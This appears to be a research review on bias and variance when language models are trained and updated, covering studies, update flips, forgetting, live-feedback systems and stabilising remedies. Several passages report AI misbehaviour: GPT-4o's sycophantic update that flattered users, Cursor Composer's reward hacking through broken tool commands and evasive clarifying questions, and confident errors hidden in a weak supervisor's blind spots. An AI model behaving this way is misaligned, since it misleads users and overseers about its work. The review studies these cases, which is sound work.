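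Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, likewise found that wrong answers often converged on one option, especially in larger models and reasoning models. They examined questions on which a majority vote over 20 answers was wrong. Some convergence is inevitable in such a sample, because a majority vote usually fails only when one wrong answer is popular, but this does not explain the differences between models. Shen and Yao also asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer and then for one after full reasoning. On MuSR, a set of problems based on short stories, the model gave the same wrong answer again for 62% of the questions it had initially got wrong.

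How the researcher asks the question can affect whether such errors count as bias. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that some confident errors on GPQA recurred for everyone who ran the test, even with different prompts. But the models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained, and accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the options. Avoiding D is a consistent error on every question where D is right if the options stay in a fixed order, but it would make the model's answers vary if the order changed each time.

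*MortarBench* (2026) tests models on mortgage applications, with two versions of the documents for each question. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on the second version if it had made one on the first. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral. The paper concludes that false beliefs cause the overwhelming majority of errors. However, guessing can produce similar ratios. If a model guessed on a fifth of the questions, with an even chance of being right each time, and had a 1% error rate on the rest, the ratio would be about 7. Distinguishing false beliefs from guesses would require asking the same question many times.

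*Latent Coherence* (2026) covers the newest models and tests whether their probability estimates agree with one another. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of a strike, an 80% chance of a delay if there is a strike, and a 10% chance of a delay if there isn't. Its estimate of the overall chance of a delay should then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. The paper compared such calculations with the model's direct estimates under several wordings. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

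The study also separates gaps that change with the wording from those that persist. GLM's gaps scattered around zero, so averaging would remove most of them. DeepSeek had the second-lowest noise of the seven models, but 44% of the variance in its gaps was persistent, the largest share of any model. Persistent gaps resemble bias but are not the same thing, because a model's estimates can agree perfectly with one another and all be wrong.

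### Applying the method to feedback schedules

None of these studies compares feedback schedules, so none tests whether per-example feedback trades bias for inconsistency. But a researcher could use Hägele and colleagues' method to compare two copies of a model, one trained on one example at a time and the other on batches.

The researcher would have to report bias and variance separately, because error-incoherence alone could suggest a trade where there is none. If the batched copy has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and the per-example copy has 0.10 for each, error-incoherence is 0.25 for the batched copy and 0.50 for the per-example copy. But the per-example copy is just as consistent and less biased.

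The final result may not be enough to assess the consistency of models that act over many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails at a task, whether it takes similar steps each time, and how much its costs vary. Two agents trained on different schedules might pass the same tests, even if one's steps are much less predictable from run to run.

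### Bias and variance when a weaker model supplies the labels

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use a different split and do compare training methods. In *weak-to-strong* training, a weaker model labels the data from which a stronger one learns. Their formula compares the scores that a model gives to various answers with the answers' true values:

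error = squared bias + variance of the scores + variance of the true values − 2 × covariance

The covariance is high when the scores and the true values rise and fall together. Suppose two answers are worth 0 and 1. A model that scores them 0 and 1 has an error of 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0. If a model gives both 0.5, its scores have no variance, but its error is 0.25. Good scores have to differ between good and bad answers, so variance in this formula is not a fault in itself.

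In the experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers for one with 8 billion. Each model learned either from examples of preferred answers or from rewards. The researchers tested these pairings on two datasets of human judgments about harmful content, which gave eight combinations. Not every combination included a reward model, so they used a model's confidence as its score, defined as how strongly its probabilities favoured one answer of a pair over the other.

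Their results allow four comparisons between strong models that learned from examples and strong models that learned from rewards. In the table, bias is the squared difference between the strong model's average score and the weak model's.

| Dataset and weak model's training | Bias, examples | Bias, rewards | Variance, examples | Variance, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, examples | 0.00095 | 0.000001 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
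| PKU-SafeRLHF, rewards | 0.00098 | 0.00002 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| HH-RLHF, examples | 0.00043 | 0.00004 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF, rewards | 0.00050 | 0.000001 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

In all four, the reward-trained model had less bias and more variance, which looks like the suspected trade-off. But bias here is measured against the weak model, which also makes mistakes, so less bias doesn't necessarily mean that the strong model was closer to the truth. The estimates also rest on only three trials. Some of the figures are smaller than the differences that random variation alone should have produced on single questions, so they are probably differences between overall averages, in which opposite errors cancel out. The higher variance could mean that the reward-trained models were less consistent, or only that they distinguished more sharply between answers. The results also compare rewards with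 examples, not two schedules of reward feedback.

Osooli and colleagues focused on what they call *blind-spot deception*, the share of a strong model's errors that it makes confidently while the weak model is unsure. The term does not imply intent to deceive. Across the eight combinations, this share had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the strong model's variance, or 0.89 without the most extreme case. Part of this correlation may be automatic, since a model whose confidence varies more widely tends to make more confident errors.

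However, variance did not predict the worst case on HH-RLHF. Errors of this kind made up 16.2% of the reward-trained strong model's errors when the weak model had learned from examples and 7.3% when it had learned from rewards, even though the variance was lower in the first case. The researchers attribute this to how the weak model's training affects where it is unsure, and therefore which of the strong model's errors fall in the weak model's blind spots.

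## Models updated repeatedly after release

A chatbot may answer the same question differently in June and July because its developer replaced the model in between, even if each version always answers that question the same way. The developer's test scores may not show this change. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly, and an update fixes ten of its wrong answers but introduces ten new errors. Accuracy is still 70%, even though 20 answers have switched between right and wrong.

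Flips can also come from sampling. If the old version answers a question correctly with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂, the chance that exactly one of them is right on a single try is

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + (p₁ − p₂)²

The first two terms on the right are the sampling variances of the two versions, which would make answers flip even without an update. Only the last term comes from the update. If both probabilities are 0.5, the answers disagree half the time even though the update changed nothing. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, they disagree 82% of the time, and the update accounts for 64 of the 82 percentage points.

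It also matters whether successive versions move in one direction or fluctuate. Suppose the right answer is 10. Five versions of one model give average answers of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and five versions of another give 11, 9, 12, 8 and 10. The variance across versions is 2 for both, but the first model is becoming steadily more biased while the second is fluctuating around the right answer. To tell these apart, a researcher needs more than two versions and the order in which they were released.

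### Answers that flip between versions

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied *negative flips*, in which a model's old version answers a question correctly and its new version gets it wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The study examined five updates within families of open-weight models, with one greedy answer per question. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, of which the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, the new versions failed 10 to 17 that the old ones had solved.

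Many of these flips affected answers that the old version had given confidently. In random pairs of one flipped and one unflipped programming problem, the old version was less confident about the flipped one 44% to 70% of the time, depending on the update and the test, where 50% would be chance. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, the figure was 74% to 84%, so flips there more often affected answers the old version was less sure about.

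In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model version 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times to separate the effect of an update from random variation in sampling. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Cacioli classified 11.0% of the questions as reliably improved and 10.3% as reliably worse. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, with 15.3% of questions reliably improved and 12.7% reliably worse.

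Some of these changes are probably noise. The test for change uses the same margin of error for every question, and for Llama a difference of two answers in ten exceeds it. A question that both versions get right half the time would therefore count as changed about half the time. Larger changes are harder to explain by chance. About 300 Llama questions changed by at least four answers in ten. Even if both versions had a 50% chance of being right on each of the 952 questions that Cacioli could analyse, only about 110 would have changed that much by chance. For Qwen, at least 280 questions, or 14% of those asked, changed by nine or ten answers out of ten, which would almost never happen by chance.

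As a check, Cacioli also randomly swapped the labels of the two versions, and Qwen's losses were within the range this produced. But swapping labels turns losses into gains without removing either, so this check can't show that the losses were noise.

Some losses were also concentrated in one subject. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics but better in the other three subjects, while Qwen3 did worse only in law. Someone who asked Llama only about physics would have seen a decline rather than random fluctuation.

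These updates changed far more than the feedback, so they are weak evidence about reward training in particular. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead followed a 7-billion-parameter model through a single course of GRPO, saving eight checkpoints. The final checkpoint solved 39.7% of a set of olympiad problems, but 58.7% were solved by at least one checkpoint. The model therefore failed 19% of the problems at the end despite having solved them earlier. When the researchers trained the same model on worked solutions instead of rewards, the figure was 15.7%, so this forgetting also happens without reward training.

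The result was more dramatic on a test of difficult science questions, where the model got 33.8% right at the end of training but 74.7% right at one or more checkpoints. But each question had four options, and a model that guessed afresh at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of them right at least once. The olympiad result is better evidence because those answers are harder to guess, though it also relies on one greedy answer per checkpoint. A tiny change in the parameters can alter an early word and with it the rest of the solution, so an answer can flip between right and wrong without much change in the model's chance of success.

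### Forgetting and the order of training

Updates can also reduce a model's average performance on tasks it could already do, which researchers call *forgetting*. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes this as a risk in every round of further training.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reward training causes less forgetting than training on worked examples. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Because forgetting depends on settings such as the step size, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. The reward-trained models kept almost all of their earlier performance, while the others lost much of theirs.

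Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how each method finds a solution. A task often has many good solutions, and reward training reinforces ones that the model already produces, so the model tends to stay close to its original behaviour. Worked examples can pull it towards a solution it would rarely have produced. To test this, the researchers also rewarded right answers without penalising wrong ones, and this caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as worked examples alone. Forgetting therefore depended on whether the model learned from its own fresh answers.

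*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reward training, across several tasks and models. Both papers used GRPO, so neither tested per-example feedback. They are good evidence that online reward training need not erode earlier skills, but both measured forgetting by average scores, where answers that changed from right to wrong would be offset by answers that changed from wrong to right.

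Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted flips question by question for nearly 30 combinations of model and training method. Training on instructions or reasoning generally caused low to moderate forgetting, which was greatest on questions about culture and factual knowledge. They found training with rewards and training on worked examples similar enough to analyse together, which seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues. But Harmon and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many other ways, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues started from the same model and matched performance on the new task.

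Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of how many answers would change from right to wrong through guessing alone, but it is too low for accurate models. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on four-option questions and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it were tested twice with no training in between, 5% of its answers would change from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 1.3 points. Some of the milder forgetting they report may therefore be due to guessing.

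The order of the training data can also affect a model's performance and safety. *TRACE* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, medicine and programming in all six possible orders. The average score ranged from 53.0 to 62.3, even with a method meant to stop the tasks from interfering with each other. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained a similar model on four datasets in two orders. With randomly selected training examples, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 7.8% of the time after one order and 15.5% after the other. With examples chosen to preserve safety, the rates were 1.0% and 0.8%.

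These differences are run-to-run variance. A model that learns from live use is trained on interactions in whatever order they happen to occur, and its developer never sees what another order would have produced. However, both experiments used worked examples, and they reordered whole datasets, which probably has a larger effect than reordering single cases.

### Nightly updates from users' reactions

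Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, comes closest to testing a model that keeps learning on the job. A small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. After each attempt a simulated user reacted, and a judge decided whether the model should learn from it. Every night the model trained on the accepted attempts and some recent earlier ones. Kongsilp ran several copies with each judge and tested them on 50 other tasks with greedy decoding. After 14 days the scores, out of 100, were as follows:

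| Judge | Average score | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| The model itself | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| None (no learning) | 14.2 | 2.2 |

The copies that learned from true outcomes improved greatly and ended almost identical, so repeated updating did not in itself make copies diverge or trade consistency for average performance. The copies that learned from the user's stated verdict did diverge, even though every attempt they learned from was a success. The simulated user often stayed silent and praised only perfect purchases, so each copy had between zero and seven attempts to learn from in two weeks. Three of these copies scored between 54 and 61, and two stayed between 14 and 19.

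With so few examples to learn from, a single mistake could also have a large effect. In later experiments, a separate model judged from the user's reactions which attempts had succeeded. It sometimes counted a failed attempt as a success because the user had politely said thanks. A copy learned from at most six attempts on its first night, so one such mistake could make up much of its training. Of the 20 copies trained this way, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended with scores of at least 28, and the remaining one had never learned from any attempt. This is some of the best evidence that training on very little feedback can make results depend heavily on chance.

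Over a longer period, poor feedback produced a clear decline. For a year, Kongsilp ran five copies that judged their own work after hearing from the user. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5. A single copy that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 on.

In a customer-service simulation, the customers could not see whether the model had completed their request, and often thanked it when it had failed. As a result, 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, solved 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Copies trained on true outcomes instead fell to 13%. About three quarters of their training examples came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often, and they got worse at other tasks. Accurate feedback can therefore still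 shift a model in one direction if it covers some skills much more than others.

Nearly all the improvement in the shop experiment came from learning to complete a purchase, so a single habit could move the score a long way. The copies with true outcomes got no second attempts, while most of the others did, so the judge was not the only difference. Every copy pooled its lessons overnight, so the experiment did not test updating after every example.

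### Companies' accounts of live feedback

The best-known failure of training on user feedback is a case of bias. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

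Frequent updating is unlikely to have caused GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the update that introduced it was one of only five major updates in about a year. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", meaning users' immediate reactions rather than the update schedule.

The episode can't show how much of the change came from the ratings, because the same update also added newer data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI had a comparison group because it first tried the model on a small number of users. But those tests measured whether people liked the model, and flattery could make them like it more. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive.

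Cursor updates its models far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Releasing a new checkpoint and collecting data for the next update take 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

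The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the model had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. The model had learned to stay silent more often, a useful shift in one direction. The account doesn't include how much its suggestions for the same code varied between checkpoints.

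Cursor can update its coding agent, Composer, every five hours. In comparisons between groups of users, Jackson and colleagues found that the trained model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. They also report two cases of reward hacking, in which the reward pushed the model steadily towards the wrong behaviour. At first they discarded any example in which Composer gave an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Its editing rate fell steeply until the team changed the reward.

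Comparing user groups can show whether a new model is better liked or more useful than the old one, but not whether updating it less often would have been better. None of these accounts compares two update intervals or reports repeated answers to the same questions. They may also overrepresent bias, because a steady trend shows up in usage figures, while changes in opposite directions largely cancel out.

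The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares kinds of feedback in a live video recommendation system. Training on users' own behaviour raised watch time by 0.610%, training on a reward model's scores raised it by 0.537%, and combining the two raised it by only 0.118%. These figures are averages across users, so they don't measure how consistent the recommendations were.

### Learning from conversations

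Conversations contain more feedback than ratings do, but it is unevenly distributed. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of users' messages refined an earlier request or commented on the answer, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. Users also wanted different things; in a sample of 5,000, about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners. A model updated after a handful of conversations could shift toward the preferences of whoever used it last. Jin and colleagues trained on stored conversations instead of a live stream, and found that they had to filter out poor examples to make the noisy feedback useful.

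In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps training a model while people use it. A second model judges each answer several times based on the user's next message, and the majority vote becomes the reward. All the votes may still be wrong in the same way, for example if polite thanks is counted as approval. The system also turns users' corrections into hints about what the answer should have been. To keep training stable, the researchers had to limit how much a hint could change the probability of any single word. In simulations, the trained model adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions.

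## Batching, averaging and other ways to reduce inconsistency

There are many ways to stabilize a model that learns from noisy feedback, including the votes and limits used in OpenClaw-RL. Some methods change the training updates, some change the finished weights, and some combine several answers when a user asks a question, so they reduce different kinds of variance.

| Remedy | Variance it reduces | Effect on bias | Main cost |
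|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Checkpoint and run-to-run | Slower removal at the same step size | Fewer updates from the same feedback |
| Smaller or shrinking steps | Checkpoint and run-to-run | Slower removal | Slow response to change |
| Subtracting a baseline | Gradient noise, and perhaps the two above | None in the simplest case | Several answers per question |
| Averaging successive weights | Checkpoint and run-to-run | Keeps traces of early bias | Lag behind a moving target |
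| Merging separately trained models | Run-to-run | None, if the models are close together | Several training runs |
| Penalty for leaving a reference model | Checkpoint and run-to-run | Keeps part of the starting bias | A second model in memory |
| Weighting feedback by reliability | Checkpoint and run-to-run | Can reduce it or add to it | Repeated votes or checks |
| Combining several answers | Sampling | None for averages, but voting can add to it | Several answers to every question |

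Many of the entries under variance come from arithmetic, because most experiments on these remedies report only average scores.

### Larger batches and smaller steps

Averaging B scored answers divides the noise variance in an update by B if the errors are independent. A developer whose hardware can't process 512 answers at once can use *gradient accumulation*, which computes the gradient for 64 answers at a time, adds it to a running total, and updates the model only when the total covers all 512. The parameters stay fixed until then, so the update is the same as for one large batch. This saves memory but not time. It also lets a system process each score as it arrives and postpone only the update.

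*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) works out the noise for a model that answers N problems in one response and earns the share it gets right. If it gets problem i right with probability pᵢ, the variance of the noise is

sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

which is at most 1/(4N). Mistakes that tend to occur together add a further term. With eight problems that the model gets right half the time, the variance is 0.031 if the results are independent. If any two results have a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.075, and no number of problems can bring it below 0.05.

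Larger batches also take longer to show a benefit, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiment. Smaller steps have a similar effect. Halving the one-number learner's step size from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces its settled variance from s²/19 to s²/39, but the learner takes about twice as long to remove the same share of its bias. Shrinking the steps during training avoids most of that delay, as long as the right answer stays the same.

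Developers can also limit individual updates by *clipping*. When a model learns from answers that an older copy of it wrote, the update multiplies each word's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a word's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5, and a clipping limit of 1.2 reduces it to 1.2. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that clipping makes updates less noisy but adds some bias.

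### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and A earns 11 points while B earns 10. As before, a single parameter z determines how likely A is. Without a baseline, the basic update raises z by 5.5α after A and lowers it by 5α after B, so the average rise is only 0.25α, much smaller than either update. With a baseline of 10.5, z rises by 0.25α after either answer, which keeps the average the same and removes the variation between updates.

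Nobody knows the average score in advance, so group methods estimate it from several answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Standard GRPO subtracts the group mean, 0.25, from each score and then divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. *Leave-one-out* methods instead compare each answer's score with the average of the other three, which is 0 for the right answer and 0.33 for each wrong one.

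| Method | Weight of the right answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Group mean, divided by standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The leave-one-out baseline keeps the update unbiased because it excludes the answer's own score. The group mean includes that score, but Han and Hu show that this only multiplies every weight by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In this example the factor is 3/4, and a larger step size can undo it.

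Dividing by the standard deviation gives more influence to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, because the standard deviation is smallest for those questions. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that this biases the training objective without improving results.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies two drawbacks of group baselines: they require several answers per question, and small groups give noisy estimates. If a model is right half the time, the average of three other answers has a standard deviation of 0.29. Zeng and colleagues reduce this noise by borrowing information from other questions:

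baseline = (1 − λ) × average for the question + λ × average for the batch

The best λ is about v/(v + d), where v is the noise variance of the question's own average and d is the variance of the true success rates across questions. Suppose the scores on a single question have an average variance of 0.15 and d is 0.10. With four answers per question, the leave-one-out average has v = 0.15/3 = 0.05, so λ is 0.33. With eight answers, λ falls to 0.18 because the question's own average is more reliable.

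In four training experiments, this baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by between 11% and 67% compared with leave-one-out. Zeng and colleagues also trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with five seeds per setting. With this baseline, its accuracy averaged 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with two, four and eight answers per question, between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points above the best alternative. They report averages over the seeds but not the spread, so it is unclear whether the baseline also made the trained models more consistent.

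A less noisy update does not prevent every failure. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) replaced the basic reward update with GRPO in a model that trained itself over ten rounds, using five seeds. In the 7-billion-parameter version, performance still dropped as far from each round's peak to its end as it had with the basic update. Clipping can also undermine the guarantee that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. According to Han and Hu, subtracting a group mean generally adds bias when developers clip the ratios word by word, unless they make a further correction.

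### Averaging successive weights

With a constant step size, the one-number learner never stops moving around the right answer, but its deviations largely cancel out over time. *Polyak averaging* uses the mean of the states the learner passes through instead of the last one. Successive states resemble each other, so averaging n of them reduces the variance by less than a factor of n. For large n, the variance of the average is approximately

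[k × s² / (2 − k)] × [(2 − k) / k] / n = s²/n

The first bracket is the settled variance of one state, and the second accounts for the resemblance between states. The step size cancels out, so the average is about as precise as a plain average of n examples. With k = 0.1, the results after 100 examples are as follows:

| What the learner uses | Starting bias left | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | 0.003% | 0.053 s² |
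| Average of the last 10 states | 0.004% | 0.038 s² |
| Average of the last 50 states | 0.09% | 0.016 s² |
| Average of 5 of the last 50 states, ten updates apart | 0.05% | 0.018 s² |
| Average of all 100 states | 9% | 0.0086 s² |

Averaging all the states gives the lowest variance but keeps 9% of the starting bias, because the early states were still far from the right answer. Leaving out the first half of the states removes almost all of this remaining bias. Five well-spaced states do nearly as well as 50 consecutive ones, which is useful when each state is a checkpoint of a large model.

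Averaging also makes a learner slower to follow change. If the right answer rises by the same amount with every example, the learner's final state is 9 examples behind and the average of its last 50 states is about 34 behind. An *exponential moving average* reduces this lag by giving recent states more weight:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

With η = 0.99, most of the weight is on the last hundred or so states. The developer needs to store only one extra copy of the model.

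The one-number learner seems to be a reasonable guide to real networks here. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) likewise models training as a weighted moving average of recent batches. In its model, two checkpoints far enough apart share almost no influential data and behave like independently trained models. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) cites a 2023 study of language models in which averaging checkpoints helped more when step sizes were large and the checkpoints were well spaced. The arithmetic predicts both results, because large steps leave more noise to remove and neighbouring checkpoints contain nearly the same noise.

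A network's answers do not change in proportion to its weights, as the one-number learner's do, so averaging checkpoints can fail if their weights are too far apart. For nearby checkpoints, *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* shows that the averaged model should score about as well as the checkpoints' average score. In a 13-billion-parameter model, averaging raised the overall score over the last fifth of training from 0.477 to as much as 0.483 and reduced its standard deviation from 0.006 to 0.004. Averaging more checkpoints also made answers to individual questions change less from one checkpoint to the next.

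Some of that steadiness arises because two neighbouring averages of 20 checkpoints share 19 of them. They would give similar answers even if neither were closer to what another training run would produce. The result is therefore good evidence of lower checkpoint variance but provides little evidence about run-to-run variance.

Other tests on models trained to predict text have had mixed results. *MaP* (2025) found that merging four to eight checkpoints made most benchmark results considerably more stable. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), an average of the model's last six checkpoints, weighted toward recent ones, consistently beat each individual checkpoint. But *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared 22 merges with the checkpoint its developers had already selected and did not find merging a decisive source of capability.

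Averaging checkpoints also gave disappointing results in a small test within reward training. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it four times on 30 competition problems. The average of three late checkpoints scored 50.83%, the same as the best single checkpoint, and the average of six scored 49.17%, a difference of only two answers out of 120. The comparison also favored the single checkpoint, because the best of 19 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the averaged models answered more consistently.

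### Merging models trained separately

In the one-number model, averaging M independently trained learners divides run-to-run variance by M, but it requires M training runs. Averaging checkpoints from one run cannot remove the effect of an accident that affected the whole run, such as an unlucky order of examples. Run-to-run variance can be large. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their Greek-reasoning model on worked examples, changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change they made to the data or the recipe.

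Merging can also turn variance between runs into variance between the merged model's replies. Suppose two runs learned to choose between two equally good answers, A and B, and ended with z = 3 and z = −3. The first gives answer A 95% of the time and the second 5%. Averaging their parameters gives z = 0, so the merged model gives each answer half the time.

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) merges reward-trained models at three stages, mainly to increase reward with less drift from the original model. An earlier paper, *Rewarded soups* (2023), merges models trained on different rewards. Some of its merged models did better than models trained on the combined rewards, which the researchers speculate was partly due to lower variance.

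Developers can also average reward models. *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several, partly because human preferences are inconsistent. If each reward model has its own quirks, averaging should weaken them.

### Staying close to a reference model

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a *reference model*, which is usually a copy of the model from before reward training:

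penalised reward = reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. For the one-number learner, we can represent the penalty as a pull back towards the starting answer, with a strength c relative to the feedback:

new θ = θ + k × (t + ε − θ) + k × c × (start − θ)

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.25, the variance settles at 0.043 s² instead of 0.053 s², but a fifth of the starting bias remains however long training continues. This remedy therefore accepts some bias to gain consistency, the reverse of what per-example feedback is suspected of doing. It also keeps the model from locking in to one of several equally good answers, so separate training runs differ less, but answers sampled from the same model still vary.

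The penalty's pull toward the starting point can help if the feedback is wrong. If a learner starts at 9, the right answer is 10 and the feedback points to 13, the learner will settle at 13 without the penalty but at 11 with c = 1.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replace the fixed reference with an exponential moving average of the model's own weights. This reference follows the model slowly, so it restrains sudden changes without permanently holding the model to its starting point. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, and its average score on seven question sets rose from 31.2% with ordinary GRPO to 34.8% with the moving reference. WARP, which also uses a moving reference, scored only 10.6% in the same setting. Zhang and Ba attribute WARP's low score to its penalizing each word for how far all the later words depart from the reference.

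A penalty can destabilise training if it is too strong for the step size. Zhang and Ba show that the gap between the model and its moving reference depends on the product of the step size, β and a measure of how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters. With η = 0.99, the gap behaves smoothly if this product is below 0.99, oscillates if it is between 0.99 and 1.99, and grows without limit if it is above 1.99.

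The penalty is also noisy, because developers usually estimate it from the one word that the model picked. Calculating it exactly for the 32 most probable words, and sampling only the rest, raised the average score to 42.3%. Ignoring the rest gave 42.2%. That shortcut makes the estimate slightly biased but less noisy, and in a synthetic test it was better for small samples and worse for large ones. It would therefore be more useful in a system that updates after every answer.

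### Weighting feedback by its reliability

Suppose two raters are both right on average, but the noise in their scores has a variance of 1 for one rater and 4 for the other. If we weight them equally, their average has a variance of 1.25. Giving the less noisy rater 80% of the weight reduces it to 0.8. *DE-Venus* (2026) applies this idea to reward training by multiplying each answer's weight in the update by an estimate of how reliable its feedback is.

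*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from disagreements between annotators. The procedure first uses the votes to estimate the true preference for each pair of responses. It then calculates how often each annotator matches those estimates, uses these match rates to improve the estimates, and repeats until they settle. Pairs on which reliable annotators agree count more in training. If all annotators are equally reliable, a 3–2 vote counts about 58% as much as a 5–0 vote.

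The method improved results on average but not in every case. On one dataset, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The Llama model scored 45.4% without the weighting and 42.5% without the reliability estimates, so most of the gain came from better guesses about which response people preferred. The procedure classed 29% of pairs as ties and discarded them, whereas counting all votes equally produced ties in 12% of pairs. Huang and colleagues did not measure how consistently the models answered.

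This kind of weighting can strengthen a shared bias. If four of five annotators favour long answers for no good reason, the procedure will tend to treat their preference as correct and the fifth annotator as unreliable. Ferrara and colleagues' proof implies that this mistake cannot be detected from the votes alone.

### Combining several answers at the time of use

An operator can have a trained model answer the same question several times, then average the answers or take a vote. When the answers are numbers or probabilities, averaging makes sampling variance inversely proportional to the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues found with o4-mini. The model has to generate the extra answers for every question. Averaging also doesn't reduce variance between training runs, because all the answers come from the same model.

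Voting is different because it can increase bias. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time. A majority vote over 25 answers is right only 15% of the time. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, voting lowers sampling variance from 0.24 to 0.13 but raises squared bias from 0.36 to 0.72. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same vote is right 85% of the time and reduces both variance and bias.

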